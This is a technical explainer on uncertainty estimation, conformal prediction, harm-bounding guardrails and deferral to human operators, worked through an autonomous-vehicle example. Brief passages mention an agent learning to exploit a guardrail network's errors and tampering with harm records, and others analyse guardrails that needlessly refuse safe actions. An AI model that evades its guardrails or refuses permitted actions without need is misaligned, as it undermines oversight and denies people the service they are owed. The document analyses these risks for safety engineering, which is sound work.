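| The vehicle's losses | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The epistemic part is zero under the 0–1 loss because all five members predict that the road is probably clear. Under the vehicle's losses, it is more than half of the total because the fifth member's prediction would lead the vehicle to stop.

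Engineers can also turn the five predictions into a credal set, the interval from 0.0001 to 0.0035. Its width, 0.0034, is another measure of epistemic uncertainty. The width depends only on the lowest and highest predictions, so it tends to grow as engineers add ensemble members, while mutual information stabilizes.

### Why ensemble members can agree and be wrong

Mutual information and credal width can reveal an unfamiliar input only if the members disagree about it, and ordinary training does not make them disagree. The members learn from the same images and labels, usually with the same architecture, so a shortcut that works for one is likely to work for all. Suppose a smooth grey patch in the centre of the image always meant an empty road in the training data. A grey trailer parked across the road could produce the same patch, and all five members might then give an obstacle a probability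 of 0.0001. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an aeroplane because the picture has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

Agreement can also increase without any gain in knowledge. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) tested two requirements: epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training data grow, and it should rise as the model gets larger, because a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways. They prove that exact mutual information meets the first requirement on average for i.i.d. data. In their experiments with ensembles, dropout and evidential networks (which predict a distribution over distributions directly), the first requirement mostly held, but larger networks had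 lower mutual information at every dataset size, the opposite of the second requirement. They attribute this to poor approximation of the posterior, not to mutual information itself, and they restored both properties with a training penalty designed to keep epistemic uncertainty at its maximum where there are no data. Without such a correction, an engineer who switches to a larger network may see epistemic uncertainty fall even though the training data include no new roads.

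Other estimates depend on different assumptions:

| Estimate | What has to hold for unfamiliar inputs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information or credal width from an ensemble | Members disagree about them | All members use the same shortcut |
| Credal width from nearby training images, as in the method of Löhr and colleagues | The network represents them as far from familiar ones | The network maps a hazard close to clear roads |
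| Conformal prediction set | They are exchangeable with the calibration cases | Coverage falls while the sets stay the same size |

### Calibration under shift since 2019

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates under shift. They distorted photographs from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, each at five strengths. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased.

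Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data, gave good calibration on undistorted images but not on strongly distorted ones. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five members were enough for most of the gain. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not have the same effect, so extra capacity alone does not explain the gain. But in a test with handwritten digits, most methods were still highly confident about images from a different dataset.

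*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a newer test of large pretrained models for geospatial images, gives less reason to rely on ensembles. Under simulated cloud, temperature scaling left one model's calibration error almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after). Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. Their members were separate probes, small output layers trained on a pretrained network, which probably limited how much they could disagree. A Gaussian-process probe did better, roughly halving overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

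### The best measure changes with the task

Researchers cannot observe a model's true uncertainty, so they usually judge a measure by how well it performs on a task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared measures on three common tasks and found that a different measure performed best on each.

In selective prediction, the model makes no prediction on the inputs with the highest uncertainty, and the score is its average loss on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. The inputs rejected last count in the most averages, so the best order rejects inputs from highest to lowest expected loss. This expected loss is the total uncertainty under the task's loss. Experiments with a random forest on forest-cover data agreed with this proof, and matching the uncertainty measure to the task's loss mattered most for the 0–1 loss.

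The second task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from other images using the epistemic uncertainty of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUROC for ensembles, which is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Unfamiliar images | Log-loss (mutual information) | Brier score | 0–1 loss |
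|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information performed best, but it beat the Brier version by at most 0.01. The 0–1 version did worst because it does not count disagreement about probabilities when the members agree on the most likely label.

That blindness helped in active learning, where the model chooses which examples people should label next. On handwritten digits and several sets of medical images, the 0–1 version needed the fewest labels because it picked examples on which plausible models disagreed about the answer. It would be a poor guide for the vehicle, because it gives the image in the earlier example a score of zero, although knowing which member was right would reduce the expected loss by 0.5.

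The ranking also depended on the task in the larger benchmark in the *probly* software package (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), but the active learning results differed from the earlier ones. In active learning on tabular data, total uncertainty consistently beat epistemic uncertainty, and no method beat an ordinary network that requested labels where its two most likely classes were closest in probability. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better, mainly because they predict better. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched the ordinary network with its best selection rule. A single network was also highly competitive in selective prediction on ImageNet, but ensembles clearly beat it at detecting images very different from the training data.

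### Whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair test

Li and colleagues think researchers should not use label uncertainty at all to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label applies, which is a separate question from whether the image came from the training distribution. A model can be unsure about a familiar image or confident about an unfamiliar one. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, so the model is rightly unsure of the label. Standard uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 models and several datasets.

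They also argue that as the training data grow without limit, the posterior narrows to a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

The usual remedies also have problems. Training a model to be unsure about a sample of outliers lowered its accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when its examples resembled later ones, a condition Li and colleagues consider unrealistic for driving. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) takes the same position and excludes detection as a test of its own epistemic measure.

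Valdenegro-Toro takes the opposite view, that model uncertainty should be the leading method for detecting unfamiliar data because it directly measures what the model has learned that bears on a prediction. He adds that a detector trained on one set of unfamiliar data will probably fail on another, so using a trained detector instead is no safer. The argument about unlimited data also has an exception. In Young's case with two regions, data from the first region never determine the labels in the second, so a flexible enough model should stay uncertain there, although the results of Fellaji and colleagues suggest that real networks often do not.

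For someone choosing an action, Li and colleagues have the better argument. A new colour of road sign is unfamiliar but harmless, while the grey trailer looks familiar and could cause a collision. A high AUROC shows that a measure responds to the kind of unfamiliar input in the benchmark, but not that it is high when the vehicle is about to make a serious mistake.

### Testing a measure by regret

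A more direct test is to check whether a measure is high where the model's prediction has high regret, meaning that its loss is much greater than that of the best possible prediction. Calculating regret requires the true probabilities of the labels. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) approximated these probabilities with images that several people had labelled. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 images; eight datasets from the DCIC collection, with subjects such as plankton and tree species; and APPA-REAL, in which people guess the ages of faces.

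They also prove which score is best for a model that may decline to answer and has to keep both its average loss and its average regret within limits. Let A(x) be the loss that even the best prediction would have on input x, and E(x) the model's regret. The model that answers as often as possible within both limits answers when

(1 − λ) × A(x) + λ × E(x) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some λ between ½ and 1. The reason is that each limit acts like a price. If loss has price u and regret has price v, answering on x costs u × (A + E) + v × E, which equals u × A + (u + v) × E. Regret counts under both limits, so its weight is never smaller than that of A. If only the limit on loss matters, λ is ½ and the score ranks inputs by total uncertainty. If only the limit on regret matters, λ is 1 and A drops out.

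Suppose these parts are 0.4 and 0.5 for image A, and 0.95 and 0 for image B. With λ at ½, the model declines B before A because B's total is higher. With λ at 1, it declines A before B because better knowledge could not improve its prediction for B.

Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic scores identified regret, then compared this ranking with the rankings from the usual tasks. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Where there are two figures, the first is for unfamiliar images similar to the training data and the second for very different ones.

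| Task compared with regret | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

A method that performs best at detection may therefore be poor at identifying regret. Selective prediction gave similar rankings mostly because loss and regret were high on the same images. On one set of tree images where loss and regret differed, the correlation fell to 0.25.

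The theorem requires the true A and E, and current methods estimate them too poorly for combining them to help much. On the two datasets where separate estimates should have helped, the best weighted sum closed only 4% and 9% of the gap that the best single estimate left. The test also treats the annotators' votes as the truth, so it cannot detect a mistake that the annotators share with the model.

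### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal sets lose their guarantee under a shift, but engineers can restore it if only the mix of inputs has changed and they know by how much. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (probability of x in the new data) / (probability of x in the old data)

Each calibration case gets the weight w(x) for its input, and so does the new case. The method treats the new case's unknown score as infinite. The cut-off is the smallest score for which the cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. The resulting set contains the true answer with probability at least 90%, provided the relation from input to label is unchanged and every new kind of input could have occurred in the old data. For label shift, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same method with a likelihood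 ratio that compares how common each label is in the new and old data.

Suppose the vehicle also estimates the distance to the next object, and the engineers want an interval that contains the true distance 90% of the time. They have 10,000 calibration cases, 5% of them at night, while 40% of cases on the new route are at night. The weights are 0.6/0.95 = 0.63 for a day case and 0.4/0.05 = 8 for a night case.

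| Size of error | By day | At night | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 metres | 8% | 48% | 10% | 24% |
| More than 4 metres | 2% | 22% | 3% | 10% |

Ordinary conformal prediction picks a cut-off of about 2 metres, which gives only 76% coverage on the new route. The weighted version picks about 4 metres and restores coverage to 90%, but that is still an average, with 98% by day and 78% at night. Tests on real data show similar gaps. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues applied four conformal methods to MiceBone, a dataset in which each image was labelled several times. All four had about 90% coverage overall, but their prediction sets contained at least 90% of the annotators' votes for only 74% to 79% of the images.

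Weighting also makes the data less informative, because a few cases count for so much. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(the sum of the weights)² / (the sum of the squared weights)

This gives about 2,800 for the 10,000 cases above. With only 60 calibration cases in the same proportions, a new night case would have 8/68, or 12%, of the total weight, so its 90% interval would have to include every possible distance.

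Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift. Ordinary intervals were just as long as without the shift, but their coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. Using the true weights gave 90.8% coverage, although coverage varied more between repetitions. In practice, engineers have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input probability q of being new, the weight is q/(1 − q). Weights estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage. One of the two classifiers Tibshirani and colleagues tried sometimes gave an input a probability of 1, which would have made its weight infinite, so they capped that classifier's probabilities.

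Engineers can use the same weights to estimate an expected loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds how far the loss under the new distribution can exceed a target when engineers choose a threshold from weighted data. For a fixed number of candidate thresholds, the main term in the bound is proportional to W/√n, where W is the largest possible weight and n is the number of cases. A maximum weight of 8 therefore requires 64 times as many cases as a maximum of 1 to keep this term the same size. Errors in the estimated weights add to the uncertainty.

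Rare harm makes this worse. If one of the five missed obstacles in the vehicle's test occurred at night, the weighted estimate of the risk of proceeding on the darker route is 1,000 × (4 × 0.63 + 1 × 8)/10,000 = 1.05, so the vehicle would stop. If all five occurred by day, the estimate is 0.32 and the vehicle would proceed, even though the true risk is 1.2. With a night miss rate of 0.0024, there is a 30% chance that 500 night approaches include no misses.

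### A test on whole environments

Since a measure's ranking depends on the task, the engineers should test it on their own decision, under conditions that played no part in building it. One procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data by environment, such as city, season, lighting or camera. Hold out whole environments, and use only the others to train the model, fit any calibration and set thresholds. Repeat with different environments held out.
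2. In each held-out environment, let the measure choose the action exactly as it would in use, and record the average loss.
3. Compare the result with always proceeding, always stopping, and using a single network's probabilities. Also compare it with stopping equally often at random. This separates the value of the measure from that of a better predictor.
4. Report the average loss, weighted by how often each environment is likely to occur, and the loss in the worst environment.

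Suppose the engineers hold out a daytime city, a night route and a foggy route, where the miss rates are 0.0004, 0.0024 and 0.004. They expect 90% of future approaches to be like the first, 8% like the second and 2% like the third. They test one rule that stops when ensemble members disagree and another that stops when an image is far from the training images. With invented but plausible rates of stopping and of catching obstacles, the expected losses might be:

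| Rule | Day | Night | Fog | Weighted average | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0.40 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 0.63 | 4.00 |
| Always stop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stop on disagreement | 0.25 | 1.40 | 3.70 | 0.41 | 3.70 |
| Stop far from training images | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Disagreement has the lowest average loss, and distance has the lowest loss in the worst environment. In fog, the disagreement rule stops on 10% of approaches and catches 10% of the missed obstacles, so it does no better than stopping at random. This failure has little effect on the average because fog is rare. An engineer who minimises average-case risk would therefore still choose disagreement, while one who wants the vehicle to cope with any of the three environments would choose distance, though in fog it barely beats always stopping.

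The worst of three environments may be much milder than the worst the vehicle will meet. Once the estimates of these losses are reasonably precise, the engineers should therefore add environments rather than approaches.

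## Use the measure to proceed, defer or block an action

A rule such as "stop when the ensemble disagrees" needs a threshold, which engineers can calculate from the losses. They can also give the vehicle a third option of handing the case to a person.

### Calculate the threshold from the losses

Suppose a remote operator can view the camera feed and decide for the vehicle, and handing over has an expected loss of 0.7, which covers the delay, the operator's time and the operator's mistakes. Proceeding has a risk of 1,000 × p, so it is the best action as long as p is below 0.7/1,000 = 0.0007. Whenever one outcome causes nearly all the harm, the threshold is the lowest expected loss among the alternatives divided by the loss from that outcome.

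At the estimate of 0.0005, proceeding has a risk of 0.5 and the vehicle should proceed. At the upper bound of 0.0014, proceeding has a risk of 1.4 and the vehicle should hand over, which has a lower risk than stopping. Stopping is now useful only when no operator answers. The table shows the scores after the original test of 10,000 approaches.

| Criterion | Proceed | Hand over | Stop | Best action |
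|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | Proceed |
| Worst-case expected loss | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1 | Hand over |
| Largest regret | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Hand over |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 50 | 0.7 | 1 | Hand over |

Under minimax regret, the vehicle proceeded when stopping was the only alternative. The option to defer to the operator changes that, because it lowers the loss of the best action at p = 0.0014 from 1 to 0.7 and so raises the regret of proceeding by 0.3. After the test of a million approaches, the top of the interval is 0.00056, so an engineer who minimises worst-case expected loss also lets the vehicle proceed.

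*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to act on a set of conflicting models. An agent can value each action under the model that is worst for that action, as in the second row of the table. Or it can switch to a default policy once the set is large enough, whatever those models predict. Switching suits inputs so unfamiliar that none of the predictions can be trusted, but engineers have to set the threshold by testing because the losses do not determine it.

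### How an average can hide a correct warning

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that checks each action beforehand and rejects it if the probability of harm may exceed a limit C. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging their probabilities of harm gives each member an equal vote, so the others can outvote the member who is right.

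Suppose ten theories about a new kind of road barrier fit the vehicle's data equally well. Under nine of them, p is 0.0001, and under the tenth it is 0.005. The average is 0.00059, which is below the threshold of 0.0007, so a vehicle that uses the average would proceed. If the tenth theory is correct, proceeding has an expected loss of 5. As long as one of the ten theories is true, a guardrail that uses the highest of the ten values cannot underestimate the risk.

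Someone who judges by average risk would not call this a mistake. Proceeding has an expected loss of 0.59, compared with 0.7 for handing over, if the ten theories are equally probable. Using the highest value suits someone who wants a limit on the true probability of harm or who doubts the weights.

If the guardrail used the highest estimate of harm from any conceivable theory, it would block every action, because some far-fetched theory always predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its posterior probability, and their bounds differ in how improbable a theory must be before the guardrail excludes it.

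### The bound for i.i.d. data

For i.i.d. data, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest value of

posterior probability of the theory × probability of harm under the theory

Call this the cautious theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some number N of observations,

probability of harm under the true theory ≤ probability of harm under the cautious theory

In the proof, the posterior concentrates on the true theory with enough i.i.d. data, so after N observations no other theory is more probable. The cautious theory has the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, so its product is at least that of the true theory. Since its posterior is no higher than the true theory's, its probability of harm must be at least as high.

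In the committee example, the tenth theory predicts 50 times as much harm as the others, so it remains the cautious theory until its posterior probability falls below a fiftieth of the leading theory's.

The theorem does not give N, which can be large when harm is rare. Suppose the true p is 0.0014, but a theory with p = 0.0005 starts out 1,000 times as probable as the true one. The guardrail would typically underestimate the risk for about the first 11,000 approaches, and the model would miss about 15 obstacles in that time.

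### The bounds for other data

When the distribution shifts, or when an agent's own choices affect what it observes, the posterior may not converge on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues use the weaker result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability.

To see why, let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Each observation z multiplies W by M(z)/T(z), where T(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and M(z) is the average over all theories, weighted by their current posteriors. The observations come from the true theory, so the average of this factor is

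Σ T(z) × M(z)/T(z) = Σ M(z) ≤ 1

with the sum running over every z that the true theory allows. W therefore never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a share ever reaches 20 times its purchase price is at most 1 in 20, or else buying it and waiting would be profitable.

This gives a weak bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

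true probability of harm ≤ the largest, over all theories, of (posterior × probability of harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

The true theory is one of the candidates, and its posterior divided by the product of δ and its prior is at least 1, so the right-hand side cannot be smaller than the true value. But it can be far too large. If each of the ten theories has a prior and posterior of 0.1 and δ is 5%, the bound is 0.1, which is 20 times the highest value on the committee. In other cases the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

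A better bound restricts the guardrail to a set of credible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's posterior always stays above α. Since the combined posterior never exceeds 1, the true theory then stays in the set, and the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. For the committee, an α just below 0.005 keeps all ten theories and gives a bound of 0.005.

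### The true theory needs a positive prior probability

All these bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues give an example that violates this condition, in which the coin is fair but the only two theories are that it is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior never stops swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

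The condition is hard to meet under a shift. For data that are not i.i.d., a theory describes the whole sequence of observations, including any changes. So the list must contain the correct account of how snow affects the camera before the vehicle's first winter. The engineers must also choose α without knowing the prior of the true theory, because they do not know which theory is true.

The records of harm can also be wrong. A theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions while the recording system works, so the data cannot show which is right. If α is small enough, the set very probably includes both. The guardrail can then reject an action that would tamper with the records, if tampering is harm under one of the theories.

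### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has up to ten visible features. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features that count. The machine explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a limit set near the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

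The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and varied the limit C on the probability of an explosion. A guardrail given the true list had almost no explosions when C was small but many when C was 10%, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A guardrail that averaged over the posterior had no explosions when C was small but many when C was larger, and it generally earned less than the one given the true list.

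The results for the credible set depended strongly on α. With α near 0, the set was large and the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, the set was small and the guardrail rarely rejected anything, so explosions became frequent. At C = 10%, they ended so many episodes early that reward started to fall. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger, but it overestimated the risk of milder actions often enough to look cautious overall. Intermediate values of α performed much like the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The rule for i.i.d. data was about as conservative as a credible set with a low α, although the data were not i.i.d.

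The experiment gives little reason to prefer an intermediate α to plain averaging. With 1,024 equally probable lists and δ at 5%, the guarantee requires a very small α, below 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of a limit on overcaution as an open problem. Another is that a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

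### Guardrails since 2024

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends worst-case reasoning to the interpretation of safety rules. It proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if the probability of harm exceeds a threshold, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the rules. The guardrail can also reject questions with a nearly impossible premise, because probabilities conditional on such a premise are unreliable.

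In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that withholds an answer if the predicted log-odds of harm from giving it exceed those from withholding it by more than a set amount. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous with this guardrail in place. The proof measures danger by the posterior given the available data, not by the truth, and it excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data. The posterior probability is also an average over explanations, so it can hide a correct warning that only a minority of them support.

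### Certified abstention under shift

Engineers can use labelled data to certify a threshold instead of listing theories. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. The model abstains if a risk score exceeds the threshold. The score comes from a logistic regression that predicts errors from signals such as the entropy of the model's probabilities and the gap between its two most likely options.

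They set the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. They split the calibration data in half, fitted the score and chose candidate thresholds on one half, and tested those thresholds on the other, starting with the strictest. A threshold passed if the upper 90% confidence limit for the error rate among answered cases was below the target. They stopped at the first failure and used the last threshold that had passed. If none passed, the model abstained on everything. The procedure keeps the error rate within the target with 90% probability if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, but it guarantees nothing under an unseen shift.

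Saeed and colleagues then measured how often the error rate exceeded the target in nine shifted environments. They trained each of two small models three times, which gives 27 tests per model. The table shows the results for a target of 10%.

| Rule | Smaller model: tests over target | Smaller model: cases answered | Larger model: tests over target | Larger model: cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
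| Threshold on the highest probability | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Answer if the conformal set has one option | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |
| SHIFT-JEV score with the stricter of two thresholds | 3 | 33% | 2 | 53% |

If the 90% guarantee had held in the shifted environments, we would expect at most about 3 violations in 27, apart from sampling noise. The full method had 4 and 6 violations. The rule in the last row certifies one threshold on familiar data and another on two deliberately different datasets, then applies the stricter one everywhere. It had the fewest violations, but Saeed and colleagues found it only after looking at the results, so it needs to be tested on new data.

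With a 5% target, the full method had no violations, but only because it answered none of the shifted cases with the smaller model and just 1.4% with the larger one. With a 20% target, it had 12 violations with the smaller model and 3 with the larger one. On two of the datasets, the smaller model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident in, so no threshold on these scores could have made many of its answers safe.

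The method also switches to a stricter threshold when a monitor detects a shift. On one set of exam questions, this reduced the share of simulated streams that exceeded the 10% target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. Monitors that tracked confidence or the inputs missed nearly every change in how often each answer was the correct one. A test on the frequencies of the predicted answers detected at least 95% of the full-strength changes, but it raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unshifted streams, above the intended 5%.

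### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Certification needs labelled cases, and an agent cannot safely collect labels by trying actions that might be disastrous. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that learns only by asking a mentor what to do. In each round, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes, and it aims to come close to the mentor's chance while asking less and less often.

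"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, if the share of rounds in which an agent asks its mentor for help falls to zero, catastrophe becomes nearly certain in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into sections, so that advice in one section reveals nothing about another. There are more sections than requests, so the agent has to guess in most of them. With 10,000 sections, a wrong choice might add a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. But an agent that guesses everywhere for a million rounds would have only about a 4 in a million chance of surviving.

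The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, and advice must carry over to similar inputs:

loss of safety from using the advice for x′ at x ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The algorithm follows a learned policy unless the input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action the policy has chosen. In that case, it queries the mentor. Learning limits the number of mistakes and the distance rule limits the harm from each, so the total extra risk shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

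Requests become rarer only slowly when inputs have many dimensions. With n dimensions and T rounds, the bound on requests grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound is about 100,000 requests in a million rounds for one dimension and 720,000 for ten. To benefit, a vehicle would need to describe its camera images in very few dimensions.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. To show why the agent needs a mentor, they describe a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without help.

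In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) show how an agent that only maximises expected reward can be made cautious. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects that trying something new could gain it little and might lose it a lot. It hands control to a mentor when the expected value of its best plan falls to −1. If L is 999 and the plan would otherwise earn the maximum, this happens when the agent assigns a 0.2% probability to permanent disaster. The agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, and it does not cause any new kind of event with a simple description before a mentor has done so. The proof assumes that the mentors are safe and, like the bounds of Bengio and colleagues, that the prior gives the true environment a positive probability.

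Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no mentor, because supervising every deployed system may be impractical. The agent can act or abstain, and abstaining always gives a reward of zero. It can learn safely by acting on inputs close to those it already handles well. If every input is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, since the agent learns nothing by abstaining and acting could be disastrous.

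### Refused safe actions

If p is 0.0005 and the vehicle hands over every clear report, the road is clear in 9,995 of 10,000 cases. The total loss is 7,000, compared with 5,000 for proceeding every time. The cautious agent in Löhr and colleagues' driving task incurred a similar kind of loss when it kept to the long detour.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of language-model agents, accepts some refusals of valid actions because an agent can try again after a refusal but can't recover from a silent failure. It sets a minimum level of safety and, among the thresholds that meet it, chooses the one that allows the most correct actions. This is reasonable if a retry is easy and can succeed, but retrying doesn't help a vehicle that refuses to cross the same safe junction every morning.

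An overly cautious system handles a low share of cases automatically, and operators approve a high share of its handovers unchanged. Needless refusals don't appear in accident figures, because an action that was never taken can't cause an accident. Engineers should have someone record, for every refusal or a random sample, whether the road was clear.

### Overloaded reviewers

The loss of 0.7 applies only if an operator is free and attentive. Suppose a fleet produces 1,000 clear reports an hour and hands over 10% of them, and each review takes a minute. Two operators can handle the 100 cases. If fog raises the share to 40%, the fleet needs seven operators. With only two, the queue grows by 280 cases an hour. A shift affects many vehicles at once, so the requests arrive together, when the cases are hardest.

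If the operators rush and overlook half of the obstacles that the model missed, the loss from handing over rises by 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 at p = 0.0014. The total is then 1.4, the same as for proceeding, and stopping has a lower loss than either. At this p, handing over is better than stopping only if the extra share of obstacles that operators overlook stays below about 21%.

Longer queues, shorter reviews and operators who approve nearly everything are signs that operators are receiving too many requests. A high approval rate can also mean that the vehicle refuses too many safe actions, so engineers should mix in test cases with known obstacles and count how many the operators catch. If capacity is short, engineers can raise the assumed loss of a handover until operators can handle the number of requests. With a loss of 0.9, the vehicle proceeds up to p = 0.0009 instead of 0.0007 and hands over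 above that. With a loss above 1, it would never hand over, because stopping would have a lower loss.

### Fallbacks that are unsafe

A moving vehicle has no option that is always safe. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is such an option, and the bandit experiment ends the episode when the guardrail rejects every action. If stopping on a motorway carries a 0.2% chance of a rear-end collision as bad as hitting an obstacle, the expected loss of stopping rises from 1 to 3, and proceeding is then better even at p = 0.0014. Handing over to an operator can also fail, because a vehicle at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in the five seconds the operator might need to respond.

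This loss appears as accidents and near misses shortly after a stop or handover. Engineers will overlook it if their records count every stop or handover as a success for the guardrail. They should record what happens in the minute after each one, estimate the loss from each fallback on each type of road, and recalculate the thresholds from those estimates.

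## Show that rare failures are rare enough

To apply the thresholds for proceeding, the engineers need to know roughly how often the model misses an obstacle in the current conditions. They can't infer this from a low overall miss rate, as the night driving example showed. If 1% of approaches are in fog and the model misses an obstacle on 1 in 100 of those, fog adds only 0.0001 to the overall miss rate, but proceeding in fog has an expected loss of 10. To rule out such a high miss rate in fog, the engineers need evidence of how the model performs in fog.

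### The rule of three

Suppose a model has no failures in n independent trials. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound for p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −np, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure at 95% confidence, or about 4,600 at 99%. Each failure increases the number of trials needed.

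| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The vehicle's original test, with 5 misses in 10,000 approaches, falls just short.

Requiring zero misses also rejects many good models. A model with a true miss rate of 0.0005 has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 approaches without a miss. A test of 19,400 approaches that allows up to 12 misses gives the same assurance, and this model would pass it about 80% of the time. The engineers have to fix the number of approaches and the number of allowed misses in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the bound looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. If they change the software after a failure, they have a new model and must restart the count.

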